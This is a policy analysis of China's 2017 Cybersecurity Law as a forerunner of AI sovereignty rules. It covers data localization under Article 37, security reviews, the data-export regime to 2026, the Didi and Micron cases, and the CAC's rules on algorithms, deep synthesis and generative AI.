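# China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law as a forerunner of AI sovereignty rules

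## What the law required and why it was passed, 2015–2017

China's Cybersecurity Law is the country's basic statute on the security of computer networks and the data they carry. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws between the full legislature's yearly sessions, adopted it on 7 November 2016 by 154 votes to none with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The law took effect on 1 June 2017, and an amended version has applied since 1 January 2026. Much of it applies to anyone who runs a network in mainland China, with duties such as keeping logs for six months, fixing vulnerabilities, checking users' real identities and deleting banned content. It was controversial abroad because it required operators of the most sensitive systems to store certain data inside mainland China and submit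 some of their technology purchases to a national security review.

The Cybersecurity Law belongs to the history of AI rules because it governed inputs that AI depends on, although the 2016 text did not mention artificial intelligence and legislators added an article on it only in 2025. AI sovereignty means a state's control over the data, computing power, models or services on which the AI used in its territory depends. The law gave the Chinese government control over data and weaker control over the equipment and services that sensitive operators bought, but it had no rules for models.

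### Sovereignty and security

Article 1 lists the law's purposes, including safeguarding "cyberspace sovereignty", the claim that a state has the right to govern networks, data and online activity within its territory. In *AI Development and the 'Fuzzy Logic' of Chinese Cyber Security*, Max Parasol explains that this claim assumes a country should be able to control information and data flows in its jurisdiction as it controls goods and services. Parasol stresses that the policy goes beyond censorship, since it also aims to keep the Chinese technology industry's valuable data in the country.

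The National Security Law of 1 July 2015 was the first Chinese law to provide for safeguarding cyberspace sovereignty, according to Conventus Law (2015). The legislature released the first draft of the Cybersecurity Law five days later. In *From the National Security Law to the Cybersecurity Law*, the media-law scholar Wei Yongzheng (2018) describes the newer law as a main companion to the older one, though the two have equal legal rank.

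The National Security Law was based on a broad view of security. In *Explanation of the National Security Law (Draft)*, Li Shishi (2015) told legislators that China was under pressure both to defend its sovereignty abroad and to protect political security and social stability at home. On that view, virus protection and the deletion of subversive posts belong in the same statute, and the Cybersecurity Law covers both.

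Article 8 (now Article 9) makes the cybersecurity and informatization departments responsible for coordinating all this, which at national level means the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, a late-2017 guide by Triolo, Sacks and colleagues, traces the agency's authority to its second role as the office of a Communist Party leading group under Xi Jinping. Its rivals included the Ministry of Public Security, which until then had held primary responsibility for protecting critical infrastructure, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulated the industry. Triolo and colleagues argue that the drafters kept the principles broad on purpose, to accommodate competing regulators. That would help explain why the two most contested articles are only a few lines long.

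### Article 37: storing data in China

The English wording here follows *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018) from DigiChina, a project now at Stanford University that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy. Article 37 (now 39) applies only to operators of critical information infrastructure. Article 31 (now 33) lists public communication and information services, power, traffic, water, finance, public service and e-government. It also includes any other infrastructure whose destruction, loss of function or data leakage might seriously endanger national security, people's livelihood or the public interest. The law left the exact scope to the State Council, China's cabinet, which had not settled it when the law took effect.

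These operators must keep personal information and important data in the country. Personal information is anything that identifies a natural person, alone or in combination with other information. The law does not define important data, and regulators worked on a definition for years afterwards. The duty covers only data that an operator gathers or produces while operating in mainland China. It would cover a foreign tourist's payment records from Shanghai, but not a state bank's records of customers at a London branch.

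The data must be stored in mainland China, which for this purpose excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). It may go abroad if business requirements make this "truly necessary" and the operator conducts a security assessment under rules from the CAC and other departments. Other laws can set different terms. Article 37 therefore requires local storage but allows exports under certain conditions. China Law & Practice's *Cracking China's Cybersecurity Law* (2017) noted that few other countries made regulatory approval the only route for exporting data, with no alternative such as the user's consent.

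A company that broke the rule faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $74,000), which was trivial for a large bank or telecom company. The more serious threat was that regulators could also suspend its business, close its website or revoke its license.

### Article 35: reviewing purchases

Article 35 (now 37) also requires these operators to undergo a review when they buy network products or services that "might impact national security". The CAC organizes the review with other State Council departments. Because the duty rests on the buyer, a foreign router maker could sell to a small retailer without any review, but a power grid might have to go through one before buying from the same company. An operator that used a product without a successful review had to stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price, which on a big equipment order would far exceed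 the fine for storing data abroad.

The article contains no test of what might affect national security, no timetable and no route of appeal. The CAC issued interim measures on 2 May 2017. Samm Sacks (2017), in *China's Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, found the most telling item in them to be the one that had reviewers also consider "other risks that could harm national security". Because that clause is so broad, the other criteria hardly limit what reviewers can consider.

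### What changed between the drafts

The legislature published a first draft in July 2015 and a second in July 2016, each for about a month of public comment, and gave the bill its third reading that autumn. Readers can follow the wording across the drafts in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (First Draft)* (2015) and the later translations.

| | First draft, 2015 | Second draft, 2016 | Final text, 2016 |
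|---|---|---|---|
| Data to keep in China | Citizens' personal information and other important data | Citizens' personal information and important business data | Personal information and important data |
| Storage abroad | Possible after an assessment | No provision for it | No provision for it |
| Critical information infrastructure | List of sectors, plus networks with massive numbers of users | Test of serious harm, no list | Shorter list of sectors, plus the test of serious harm |

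The legislature's own account of the second draft, in DigiChina's *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)* (2016), reports that companies, experts and some government departments asked for the storage requirement to be clearly limited to data from operations inside China. Local governments, other departments and members of the public wanted important business data to be kept in the country too. The second draft adopted both changes. It also removed the option of storing data abroad, without explanation. China Law & Practice suggested that this deletion might even bar companies from keeping a second copy on a foreign server.

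The definition of critical information infrastructure changed between drafts. The second draft dropped the first draft's list of sectors because some legislators preferred to leave it to the State Council. The third draft restored the list, as National Law Review reported at the time, but networks with massive numbers of users never returned to the text. Internet companies could still be covered, because CAC guidelines of July 2016 already treated a website as critical if it had more than a million visits a day, or if a breach could affect more than a million people.

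### Official reasons and earlier laws

Officials presented the law as a defense. On the day it was adopted, Yang Heqing, a Standing Committee official, said China was among the countries facing the greatest internet security risks, according to Reuters' *China adopts cybersecurity law in face of overseas opposition* (2016). Chinese specialists connected the law with Edward Snowden, the American contractor who exposed US surveillance programs in 2013. CCPIT's *Draft law puts information security at center stage* (2015) reports that they said his disclosures had amplified calls for stronger legislation. Distrust of American suppliers predated them. Graham Webster noted in written testimony to a US congressional commission that Chinese commentators had singled out eight companies, including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, before anyone had heard of Snowden.

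Storing data in China does not by itself protect it from hackers, who can reach a badly protected server in Beijing as easily as one in California. Sacks called the belief that location determines data security widespread in China but inaccurate. Location does determine whose police can seize the server and whose courts have jurisdiction over it, so the rule makes more sense as a way to gain legal control than as a way to stop hackers.

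China had restricted the storage of some data abroad before the Cybersecurity Law. China Law & Practice lists sector rules covering banking data (2011), credit data (2013) and health information (2014). A draft of the Counterterrorism Law would have required telecom and internet providers to keep their servers and user data in China, but legislators dropped the provision before passing that law in December 2015. The Cybersecurity Law extended the requirement from a few industries to every operator that counted as critical.

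Russia had a general data-localization rule before China did. Its Federal Law No. 242-FZ, adopted in July 2014 and in force since 1 September 2015, requires companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data to record and store it in databases in Russia. The law covers more companies than the Chinese rule, which is confined to critical infrastructure, but less data, because the Chinese rule also covers foreigners' personal information and "important data", which need not be about people. Russia also let companies keep copies abroad.

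### Objections from foreign business

More than 40 business groups, including the American Chamber of Commerce in China, objected to the law. Global associations raised the matter with Premier Li Keqiang after the second draft, according to Gowling WLG's *Second draft of China's new cyber security law raises concerns*. Multinationals feared that the law would be used to favor domestic technology, according to Covington's 2016 note to clients, *China Releases Second Draft of Cybersecurity Law*. Much of the worry was about the phrase "secure and controllable", which had appeared in a 2014 circular on bank technology. Business groups suspected that it would require suppliers to show Chinese authorities how their products worked.

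Zhao Zeliang, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, replied that such requirements applied only to products that were sold into critical information infrastructure and might affect national security, and that nobody intended them as trade barriers. USITO's *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law* reports this answer from the American technology industry's side and objects that the rules were extremely broad and that mostly government bodies and local firms helped set them.

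The lobbying had some effect. The US-China Business Council's *Comments on the Cybersecurity Law (Second Draft)* (2016), on behalf of nearly 200 companies, welcomed the removal of IP addresses from the definition of personal information. But the core provisions stayed, and WilmerHale's *China's Cybersecurity Law Imposes New Requirements on Doing Business in China* (2016) found the final text largely consistent with the drafts. It is hard to tell from the text whether the motive was security or protectionism, because a review without published criteria can serve either purpose, and a supplier that fails it may never learn the reason.

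### What DigiChina's analysts expected

Sacks, a DigiChina author, called the law the "keystone in an arch" of security legislation and expected officials to enforce it selectively. The government and Chinese customers would find a way through the reviews for foreign companies they wanted to work with, and would have an easy way to refuse the others. Sacks also expected resistance from inside China. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, had argued since at least 2015 that data restrictions would hurt Chinese internet companies abroad.

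By October 2017 the US government had complained at the World Trade Organization about China's draft export rules. Sacks, Paul Triolo and Webster replied in New America's *Beyond the Worst-Case Assumptions on China's Cybersecurity Law* (2017) that the outcome might be less bleak than Washington assumed. They had some evidence, since the CAC had retreated within weeks when foreign and Chinese companies protested an April draft that extended localization far beyond critical operators. But Triolo and colleagues thought that regulators would probably interpret "critical information infrastructure" very broadly, and that storage in China might become the default even for companies with no clear duty to comply.

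### Apple's iCloud in Guizhou

Apple's actions fit that last prediction. In July 2017, six weeks after the law took effect, the company announced a data center in the southwestern province of Guizhou with Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a firm owned by the provincial government. On 28 February 2018, the firm took over operating iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for accounts registered in mainland China.

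Article 37 required operators of critical information infrastructure to store in mainland China the personal information they gathered there. If iCloud counted as such infrastructure, the rule covered the contacts and photos in mainland users' accounts. Nobody had yet fixed the boundaries of that category, but Apple moved the data to China anyway. It also moved the accounts' encryption keys, which Article 37 does not mention. The keys matter because Article 28 (now 30) obliges network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies. While the keys were in the United States, Chinese authorities had to go through American legal channels to obtain an account's contents.

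In *China's 2021 Data Security Law*, Aynne Kokas cites Apple's data center and a Qualcomm facility in Guiyang, Guizhou's capital, as responses to the law. Kokas also describes the law as requiring the transfer of important data to "Chinese government-run servers", which goes beyond its wording. Article 37 requires the data to be stored in China but does not specify who must own or run the servers, so a private operator could comply by using its own servers in Shanghai. Apple did end up with a state-owned partner, but that was because China's licensing rules kept foreign companies from running cloud services alone. Kokas's point about access is stronger. Once data and keys are in the country, the state can demand them from private operators as well as state-owned ones.

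### Three senses of "forerunner"

The law could be a forerunner of AI sovereignty rules in three senses. It could be the legal basis for later Chinese rules on data, algorithms and AI. It could be a template, with regulators reusing its method of passing a broad statute, adding details later, and leaving security assessments to the CAC's discretion. Or it could be an example that other governments copied. Parasol thought that some mainly non-democratic countries might copy it, but Russia's law was already in force by 2015, so a law's resemblance to the Chinese text is not enough to prove copying.

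## How the localization clause became a system for controlling data exports, 2017–2026

Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, required operators of critical information infrastructure to undergo a security assessment before sending data abroad, but the CAC did not create the assessment until 2022. By then two other laws had extended the requirement to companies that do not run critical infrastructure, and the CAC soon had more applications than it could process.

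### Two drafts that never took effect

The CAC published its first draft rules for the export assessment on 11 April 2017. The draft extended the localization duty from critical operators to all "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. A hotel chain with a booking website would have had to keep its guests' data in China and assess every transfer abroad. It could have done most assessments itself, but a regulator would have had to organize the assessment if the data covered 500,000 people or exceeded 1,000 gigabytes.

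After companies protested, the CAC dropped the general storage duty and proposed to delay compliance until the end of 2018, but it never issued that version. On 13 June 2019 it released a draft covering only personal information, which would have required every network operator to apply to its provincial cyberspace office before exporting such data. *Security Assessment of Data Exports* (Hong Yanqing, 2022) lists both drafts among the steps toward the final rules. Both were legally as well as politically weak, because Article 37 covered only critical operators and the drafts tried to bind everyone else too.

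### The laws of 2021

The legislature supplied the missing authority in 2021 by passing the Data Security Law in June and the Personal Information Protection Law in August. Both were in force by November.

The Data Security Law covers all data, on paper as well as online, and grades it by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause. It put the category of "important data" into practice by ordering ministries and regions to catalog such data, and it let the CAC write export rules for important data held by any company. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes important data as data on specific fields, groups or regions, or data of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if compromised.

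The Personal Information Protection Law, China's general privacy law, gave companies three main routes for sending personal information abroad: the CAC's export assessment, a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or certification by an approved body. It also extended the duty to store personal information in China to any company that handles more of it than a limit set by the CAC. In 2016 legislators had left networks with "massive numbers of users" out of the definition of critical infrastructure, but the privacy law brought many of the companies running them under the storage rule because of how much personal information they handle.

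The State Council's 2021 regulation also settled how critical infrastructure is identified. Yin and colleagues explain that the authorities designate it, rather than leaving operators to assess themselves. A company therefore no longer has to guess whether Article 37 applies to it, as Apple had to in 2017.

### The export assessment of 2022

The CAC issued the *Measures for the Security Assessment of Data Exports* (2022) on 7 July, and they took effect on 1 September. A company had to apply for an assessment in any of these cases:

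- It exported important data.
- It exported any personal information and either ran critical infrastructure or handled the personal information of at least a million people.
- Since 1 January of the previous year, it had exported personal information on 100,000 people, or sensitive personal information on 10,000.

Sensitive personal information includes bank account details, people's movements and data on children under 14. The applicant first assessed the purpose and necessity of the transfer, the amount and sensitivity of the data, and the recipient's ability to protect it. It then applied through the provincial cyberspace office to the CAC, which decided whether to allow the transfer.

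In July 2022, the CAC told reporters that exporting data included letting someone abroad view data stored in China. If an engineer in California logged in to train an AI model on customer records stored in Shanghai, that would therefore count as an export. For AI, these rules control which data foreign developers can access, but they don't control the model itself.

Approvals were slow in the first year. Lawyers who spoke to ION Analytics estimated that companies had filed about 3,000 applications with provincial regulators, but that only 40 to 50 companies had received final approval by mid-August 2023. A company that failed was supposed to stop exporting data immediately, which is hard if its payroll or order system runs on servers abroad.

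### What the CAC relaxed in March 2024

The CAC published a draft relaxation of the rules in September 2023 and issued the final *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows* on 22 March 2024, effective the same day. The provisions raised the assessment threshold for non-sensitive personal information from 100,000 people to a million. They also shortened the counting period, which now starts on 1 January of the current year. Under the 2022 rules, it started on 1 January of the previous year and could cover almost 24 months.

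Suppose a toy company in Shanghai has 600,000 customers and does not run critical infrastructure. In one year it sends the names and email addresses of 500,000 of them to a marketing team in Singapore. Under the 2022 rules, it would have needed an export assessment because it had sent abroad the data of more than 100,000 people. Under the rules in force since March 2024, it needs only a certificate or a standard contract filed with the provincial cyberspace office. The table changes one of these facts at a time.

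| The company's exports | 2022 rules | Since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive data on 500,000 people in one year | Export assessment | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive data on 60,000 people last year and another 60,000 this year | Export assessment, because the total is 120,000 | No filing |
| Data on 500,000 people, and the company runs critical infrastructure | Export assessment | Export assessment, unless an exemption applies |
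| Data on 500,000 people that count as important data | Export assessment | Export assessment, with no exemption |

The exemptions depend on why a company exports the data. It needs none of the three procedures if it must export personal information to fulfill a contract with the person concerned, such as a flight or hotel booking, a payment or a parcel delivery. Exports needed to manage staff across borders or respond to emergencies are also exempt. If the 500,000 people had booked rooms in Singapore through a travel site, the site could send the hotels the details they needed without filing anything. The ordinary rules would apply if the site also wanted to use the data for advertising.

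According to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026), a company that uses contracts or certification must apply for an assessment once it has exported data on more than a million people since 1 January, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. The assessment also covers the data the company was already exporting under the contract or certificate.

### What stayed uncertain

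Sacks, Zeng and Webster (2024) found in *Moving Data, Moving Target* that the new rules brought real relief to small and medium-sized companies. They expected less relief for large ones, since passing a million users is not hard in a country with about 1.09 billion people online. They also listed questions the rules left to officials, above all what counts as important data and who decides whether an export is "necessary".

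The rule is unclear about who must identify important data. The 2023 draft suggested that the government would notify companies that held any. The final text kept that idea, so a company need not apply for an assessment of important data unless the authorities have notified it or published the category. But the CAC added a requirement that companies identify and declare important data themselves. Sacks and colleagues thought the ambiguity was probably deliberate, because State Council regulations in force since January 2025 also contain both duties. Read literally, the text protects a company that exports without applying, but it may not protect one that failed to declare what it held.

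Regulators have since defined parts of the category, one industry at a time. The Beijing Municipal Government lists data from systems that can remotely start a car, unlock its doors or close its windows. In June 2026 six agencies issued a guide for financial information services. *From Principles to Detailed Rules* (Duan Zhichao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guide sets numerical tests for when the volume of personal information may make it important data. For a company in that industry, the number of people in a file could therefore count toward the personal-information thresholds and also affect whether the file is important data. China completed its first export assessment of satellite imaging data only in May 2026, a delay the state broadcaster blamed on overlapping regulations and the difficulty of judging sensitivity (CGTN, *China completes first remote sensing data export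 security review*, 2026).

### Free trade zones and certification

The 2024 provisions also let free trade zones write "negative lists" of data that still need one of the three procedures. Qualifying companies can export other data without these procedures. Tianjin published the first such list in May 2024, and Beijing followed in August. Shanghai instead began with a list of data that companies could export freely.

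Sacks and colleagues asked what a company would have to do to qualify, and whether it might have to move its data center. The Beijing Municipal Government has since answered for its own zones in a 2026 filing guide, which requires a company to be registered in the free trade zone or in the city's pilot area for opening up service industries, and to carry out its cross-border data business there. District officials check the company's application within ten working days, and then city departments review it together. By June 2025 five places had lists covering 17 industries, and China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that Shanghai expanded its own in May 2026.

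Certification was the last of the three routes to get full rules. The CAC and the market regulator issued them in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. The same middle group that can use the standard contract, including the toy company, can use certification. Critical operators cannot use it, and it cannot be used to export important data.

The trade consultant Nigel Cory (2026) argued in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that none of this easing had yet proved substantive or commercially significant. That seems too strong for mid-sized companies, since the toy company no longer needs a government decision before it can use its own customer list abroad. His claim is fairer for large platforms and for anyone who holds important data.

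### Approvals and fines

Official figures suggest that regulators refuse few applications outright. The CAC said it had approved more than 90 percent of data exports in 2024, Holly Chik reported in the South China Morning Post. Most projects that failed did so because the company had not obtained people's consent as the law requires. MLex's *China completes 298 data-export security assessments by March, regulator says* (2025) gives the most detailed count. Of the 298 assessments, 44 involved important data, and seven of those failed.

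The approval rate makes the system look more open than it is. First, it leaves out companies still waiting for a decision. Current and former officials told China Economic Review that the CAC had approved only about a quarter of all applications under the 2022 thresholds, which is compatible with a high pass rate among the cases it had decided. Second, an approval can be partial. The CAC failed about one in six of the 44 projects with important data, but it held back more than a third of the data items they covered, clearing 325 of 509.

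The costs to companies are harder to measure. Sacks and colleagues describe lengthy preparation and long waits but do not estimate their cost, and the official figures exclude companies that redesigned their systems or gave up on exporting data.

Recent penalties show that officials, not companies, decide which data exports are necessary, and that they decide field by field. *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (Luo, 2026) describes a hotel management company that applied to export data from online reservations. The CAC approved the transfer but rejected certain data fields as unnecessary. The company sent them anyway, and Shanghai regulators fined it. A property manager that had used none of the three procedures got only a warning. Luo infers that regulators may treat defying a refusal as worse than never having applied.

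In June 2026 the Shanghai regulator announced a fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for Ctrip, the mainland business of the travel company Trip.com. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls it the highest yet for breaking the export rules. Specialists disagree about what Ctrip did wrong. Luo writes that the company did not fully comply with an approval it had obtained, while China Briefing presumes that it skipped or mishandled the assessment. The regulator's short announcement is consistent with both accounts, so it is hard for other companies to learn from the case.

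### The cybersecurity review: Didi and Micron

The cybersecurity review under Article 35 began as a check on what critical operators bought, but it also grew well beyond that purpose. On 2 July 2021 the CAC opened a review of Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, two days after Didi listed its shares in New York. The CAC stopped Didi from registering new users and then ordered app stores to remove the app.

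The review measures then in force covered purchases by critical operators, but the CAC did not identify any purchase by Didi. Eight days later it published a draft that extended reviews to companies that held data on more than a million users and wanted to list abroad. The final version, adopted that December, also covered data handling that might affect national security. The CAC had therefore used its new power before writing it into the rules. Cory notes that the CAC can still open reviews on its own initiative, and calls the system a discretionary tool of state power.

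On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and fined its chairman and its president a million yuan each. The company's fine was a little under 5 percent of its 2021 revenue, and the Personal Information Protection Law caps fines at 5 percent. The CAC listed 16 violations, including taking nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and collecting 107 million records of passengers' faces. It also said that Didi's data handling had created serious national security risks, but it refused to describe them and never published the decision. Outsiders can therefore judge the privacy case against Didi but cannot check the security case that had started the review.

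In March 2023 the CAC opened a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Two months later it announced that Micron's products had failed the review and told critical infrastructure operators to stop buying them. Article 35 puts the duty to seek a review on the buyer, but here the CAC started with the supplier, and its one decision applied to all those operators. The CAC cited security risks to critical infrastructure but, as Cory points out, never disclosed the facts behind them. Many observers saw the decision as retaliation for American export controls on chips, but without published findings, nobody outside the government can confirm that or rule it out. The case matters for AI sovereignty because the review lets the government decide whose chips go into the most sensitive Chinese systems, whereas the export rules control where data can go.

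### The 2025 amendments

The legislature passed the amendments to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. Article 59 (now 61) had capped fines for neglecting basic security duties at 1 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure and 100,000 yuan for other operators. An ordinary operator that refuses to fix a problem, or whose neglect causes harm, now faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 2 million yuan for severe consequences, such as a large data leak, and to 10 million yuan for exceptionally severe ones, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The individuals responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan.

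In CSET's translation, the maximum fines of 10 million yuan and 2 million yuan both apply to critical operators and to other companies, although an ordinary company would rarely disable critical infrastructure through its own neglect. *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (Library of Congress, 2026) instead presents the higher maximum as applying to critical operators and the lower one to other companies.

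Article 75 (now 77) covers conduct abroad. It used to apply to foreigners who attacked or damaged China's critical infrastructure with serious results. It now makes them liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, and if the consequences are severe, the police can freeze their assets. Cory warns that the article might now cover foreign cloud and software companies that process data related to China anywhere in the world. The activity must still endanger cybersecurity, so processing such data would not be enough by itself. But the law defines cybersecurity to include keeping data secret and intact and preventing accidents, so a foreign cloud company that carelessly leaked Chinese customers' records might be liable.

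The amendment also removed the law's own penalty for breaking the localization rule, a fine of at most 500,000 yuan. Article 71 now refers such cases to "relevant laws and administrative regulations". For personal information, the relevant law is the Personal Information Protection Law, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. For important data, it is the Data Security Law, with a maximum fine of 10 million yuan. Regulators could already use those laws against critical operators, but a company could argue that the Cybersecurity Law's much lower fine applied instead.

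## How far China's algorithm and AI rules grew out of the law, 2017–2026

China regulates AI mainly through three sets of rules that the CAC drafted and other ministries co-signed. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what posts, products or delivery jobs an app shows each user, took effect on 1 March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video, followed in January 2023, and rules on public generative AI services, such as chatbots, followed in August 2023. All three cite the Cybersecurity Law as a legal basis, but they also include much that the law does not cover, such as a register of algorithms and protection for couriers' pay.

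### Duties taken from the Cybersecurity Law

Chinese ministries usually open their rules by naming the laws that authorize them. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) list the Cybersecurity Law, the two data laws of 2021 and a State Council regulation on internet information services. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) cite the same four in the same order, and its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) keep the three laws but replace the regulation with a law on scientific and technological progress. The three laws appear in order of adoption, so the Cybersecurity Law's first place is weak evidence of its importance.

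The wording of the duties is better evidence that the later rules grew out of the law. Under Article 47 (now 49) of the Cybersecurity Law, a network operator that finds banned information must stop transmitting it, delete it, prevent it from spreading, keep records and report it. The recommendation rules repeat those steps almost word for word. Under Article 50 (now 52), the CAC notifies "relevant institutions" to block banned information from abroad, and the generative AI measures use nearly the same wording for foreign AI services that break Chinese rules.

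The generative AI measures also rely on the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, since they set no fines of their own. They refer regulators to the penalties in that law and the others they cite, so a chatbot company could be fined under the Cybersecurity Law. In CSET's translation of the amended version, an operator that ignores an order to remove banned content can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally severe.

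| | Cybersecurity Law | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CAC's role | Coordinates other agencies | Coordinates other agencies | Coordinates other agencies | First in a list of responsible agencies |
| Real names | Required for network access, posting and messaging | Only a system for "user registration" | Required before users can publish | No article |
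| What triggers a security assessment | A critical operator's plan to send data abroad | A service's power to influence the public | The same, or tools that edit faces and voices | A service's power to influence the public |
| Storage in China | Required of critical operators | No article | No article | No article |

The generative AI measures have no real-name article, but the deep synthesis rules' real-name requirement already applies to most chatbots because those rules also cover text generation and question-and-answer dialogue.

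The Cybersecurity Law and the AI rules both require security assessments, but the assessments have little in common. The law's assessment is about data exports, while the AI rules require one for services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that they could influence what people think or get them to act together. A popular chatbot therefore needs an assessment under the AI rules even if its data never leave China.

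### The algorithm registry

The recommendation rules also created the algorithm registry, a CAC database of algorithms that could influence or mobilize the public. The Cybersecurity Law has no counterpart to it. Within ten working days of launching a service that uses one of these algorithms, the provider must file the algorithm's type, its use and a security self-assessment. If the filing is complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app. Providers that fail to file can be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

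Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that developers must also disclose the datasets they used for training, and that the public sees only a limited version of each filing. Some companies had to make more than five filings for one app because each covered a different algorithm. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss the filings, the officials reportedly showed little understanding of the technical details, and the companies resorted to metaphors.

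Regulators nevertheless reused the registry in both later sets of rules. Sheehan compares it to scaffolding because each new regulation can add requirements to an existing system.

### News feeds, face swaps and delivery workers

Sheehan traced the rules' terms and clauses back through Chinese media, scholarship and policy debates. The phrase "algorithmic recommendation" first appeared in state media in 2017, during a Communist Party backlash against the news apps of ByteDance, later famous for TikTok. ByteDance's Toutiao app let software choose each reader's stories, which threatened the party's ability to decide what the public read about. In response, the 2021 rules required platforms to intervene manually in lists of trending topics.

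The deep synthesis rules had a different trigger. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) begins their history with face-swap videos that caught the public's attention and alerted officials to the danger of deepfakes. The technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more innocuous term, and regulators adopted it.

Concern about delivery workers came from outside the government. In 2020 a magazine article, drawing on research by Chinese labor sociologists, described how delivery companies' algorithms set routes and deadlines that endangered couriers. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added a clause requiring companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns.

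Other clauses came from other agencies and older rules. Graham Webster's notes to DigiChina's translation show that the final text gained an article against monopolistic uses of algorithms after the market regulator joined the CAC as a co-issuer. The text's ban on algorithmic fake news resembles an article in 2019 rules on online audio and video.

Some of these origins are connected to the Cybersecurity Law. Controlling online content was already one of the law's purposes, and Sheehan calls the recommendation rules as much a matter of internet regulation as of AI. But the law's duty to delete banned posts did not cover how legal ones were ranked. Toutiao could undermine the party's message by putting celebrity gossip above a speech by Xi Jinping, so regulators needed a new rule on ranking. The delivery clause is the clearest case of an independent origin, because nothing in the Cybersecurity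 Law deals with working conditions.

Sheehan also finds that China entered AI regulation through algorithms rather than training data or computing power. That weakens any claim that the AI rules came from data localization, and none of the three rules contains a localization clause. But the finding partly reflects his choice to study national documents that explicitly and primarily targeted AI or algorithms. He left out the Personal Information Protection Law, even though he recognized that it affected AI development. His evidence explains where the algorithm rules came from but cannot show how much data law matters to AI overall.

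### The national AI law that did not arrive

In the 2023 paper, Sheehan also thought China was following the blueprint of the Cybersecurity Law for AI, only faster. Ministries governed the Chinese internet through narrow regulations in the 2000s and early 2010s, and the Cybersecurity Law then built on them as a "capstone", a broad statute covering the whole field. Sheehan saw the three sets of rules as the narrow stage for AI and expected a national AI law to follow.

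He had good reason to expect a national AI law, since the State Council had announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft that year. He thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and take six to eighteen months to revise, which would have meant passage by about mid-2026. By February 2024 he was more cautious and wrote that China was debating whether to have such a law at all. The State Council then left the draft out of its 2025 legislative plan, and China still had no national AI law in December 2026.

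The legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to building up training data and computing power. The state must also improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision, and encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity.

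Article 20 does not oblige companies to do anything. "The state" is the subject of both its sentences, and none of the law's penalty clauses mentions the article. A developer that ignored every risk in its model might still break the generative AI measures or the data laws. Even the state's duties are too general to enforce, because the article sets no deadline, budget or minimum standard. It may become useful later if regulators cite its line on security supervision as authority for new AI rules.

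Only the first half of Sheehan's pattern has therefore held so far, since China has issued narrow AI rules but no broad AI law. The Chinese internet had narrow rules for well over a decade before it got a broad law, so three more years without an AI law count against the faster schedule but do not prove him wrong about the direction. His account suggests a reason for the delay. The CAC can fix a flawed regulation by issuing another one, as it did when ChatGPT appeared five days after the CAC had finished the deep synthesis rules. A statute would be harder to revise, and the technology is still changing quickly.

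### Training data

Several current rules give China AI sovereignty in practice, and they rest on different legal powers. The generative AI measures require providers to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Providers must also take effective steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The April 2023 draft had required them to ensure those qualities, which Sheehan thought might be impossible for models trained on text from millions of websites. The final version also exempted developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China.

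These requirements concern the quality and legality of the data. Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law governs where critical operators keep it, and the data laws of 2021 govern this for other companies. The Cybersecurity Law is therefore one of several legal bases for regulating training data, and most AI developers are more likely to encounter the newer ones.

### Foreign models in China

None of the three sets of rules bans foreign models by name. If a foreign chatbot breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have it blocked, using the method in Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rules by building its app on an American model, because the generative AI measures also treat companies that provide services through programming interfaces as providers. If the app could influence the public, the company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm.

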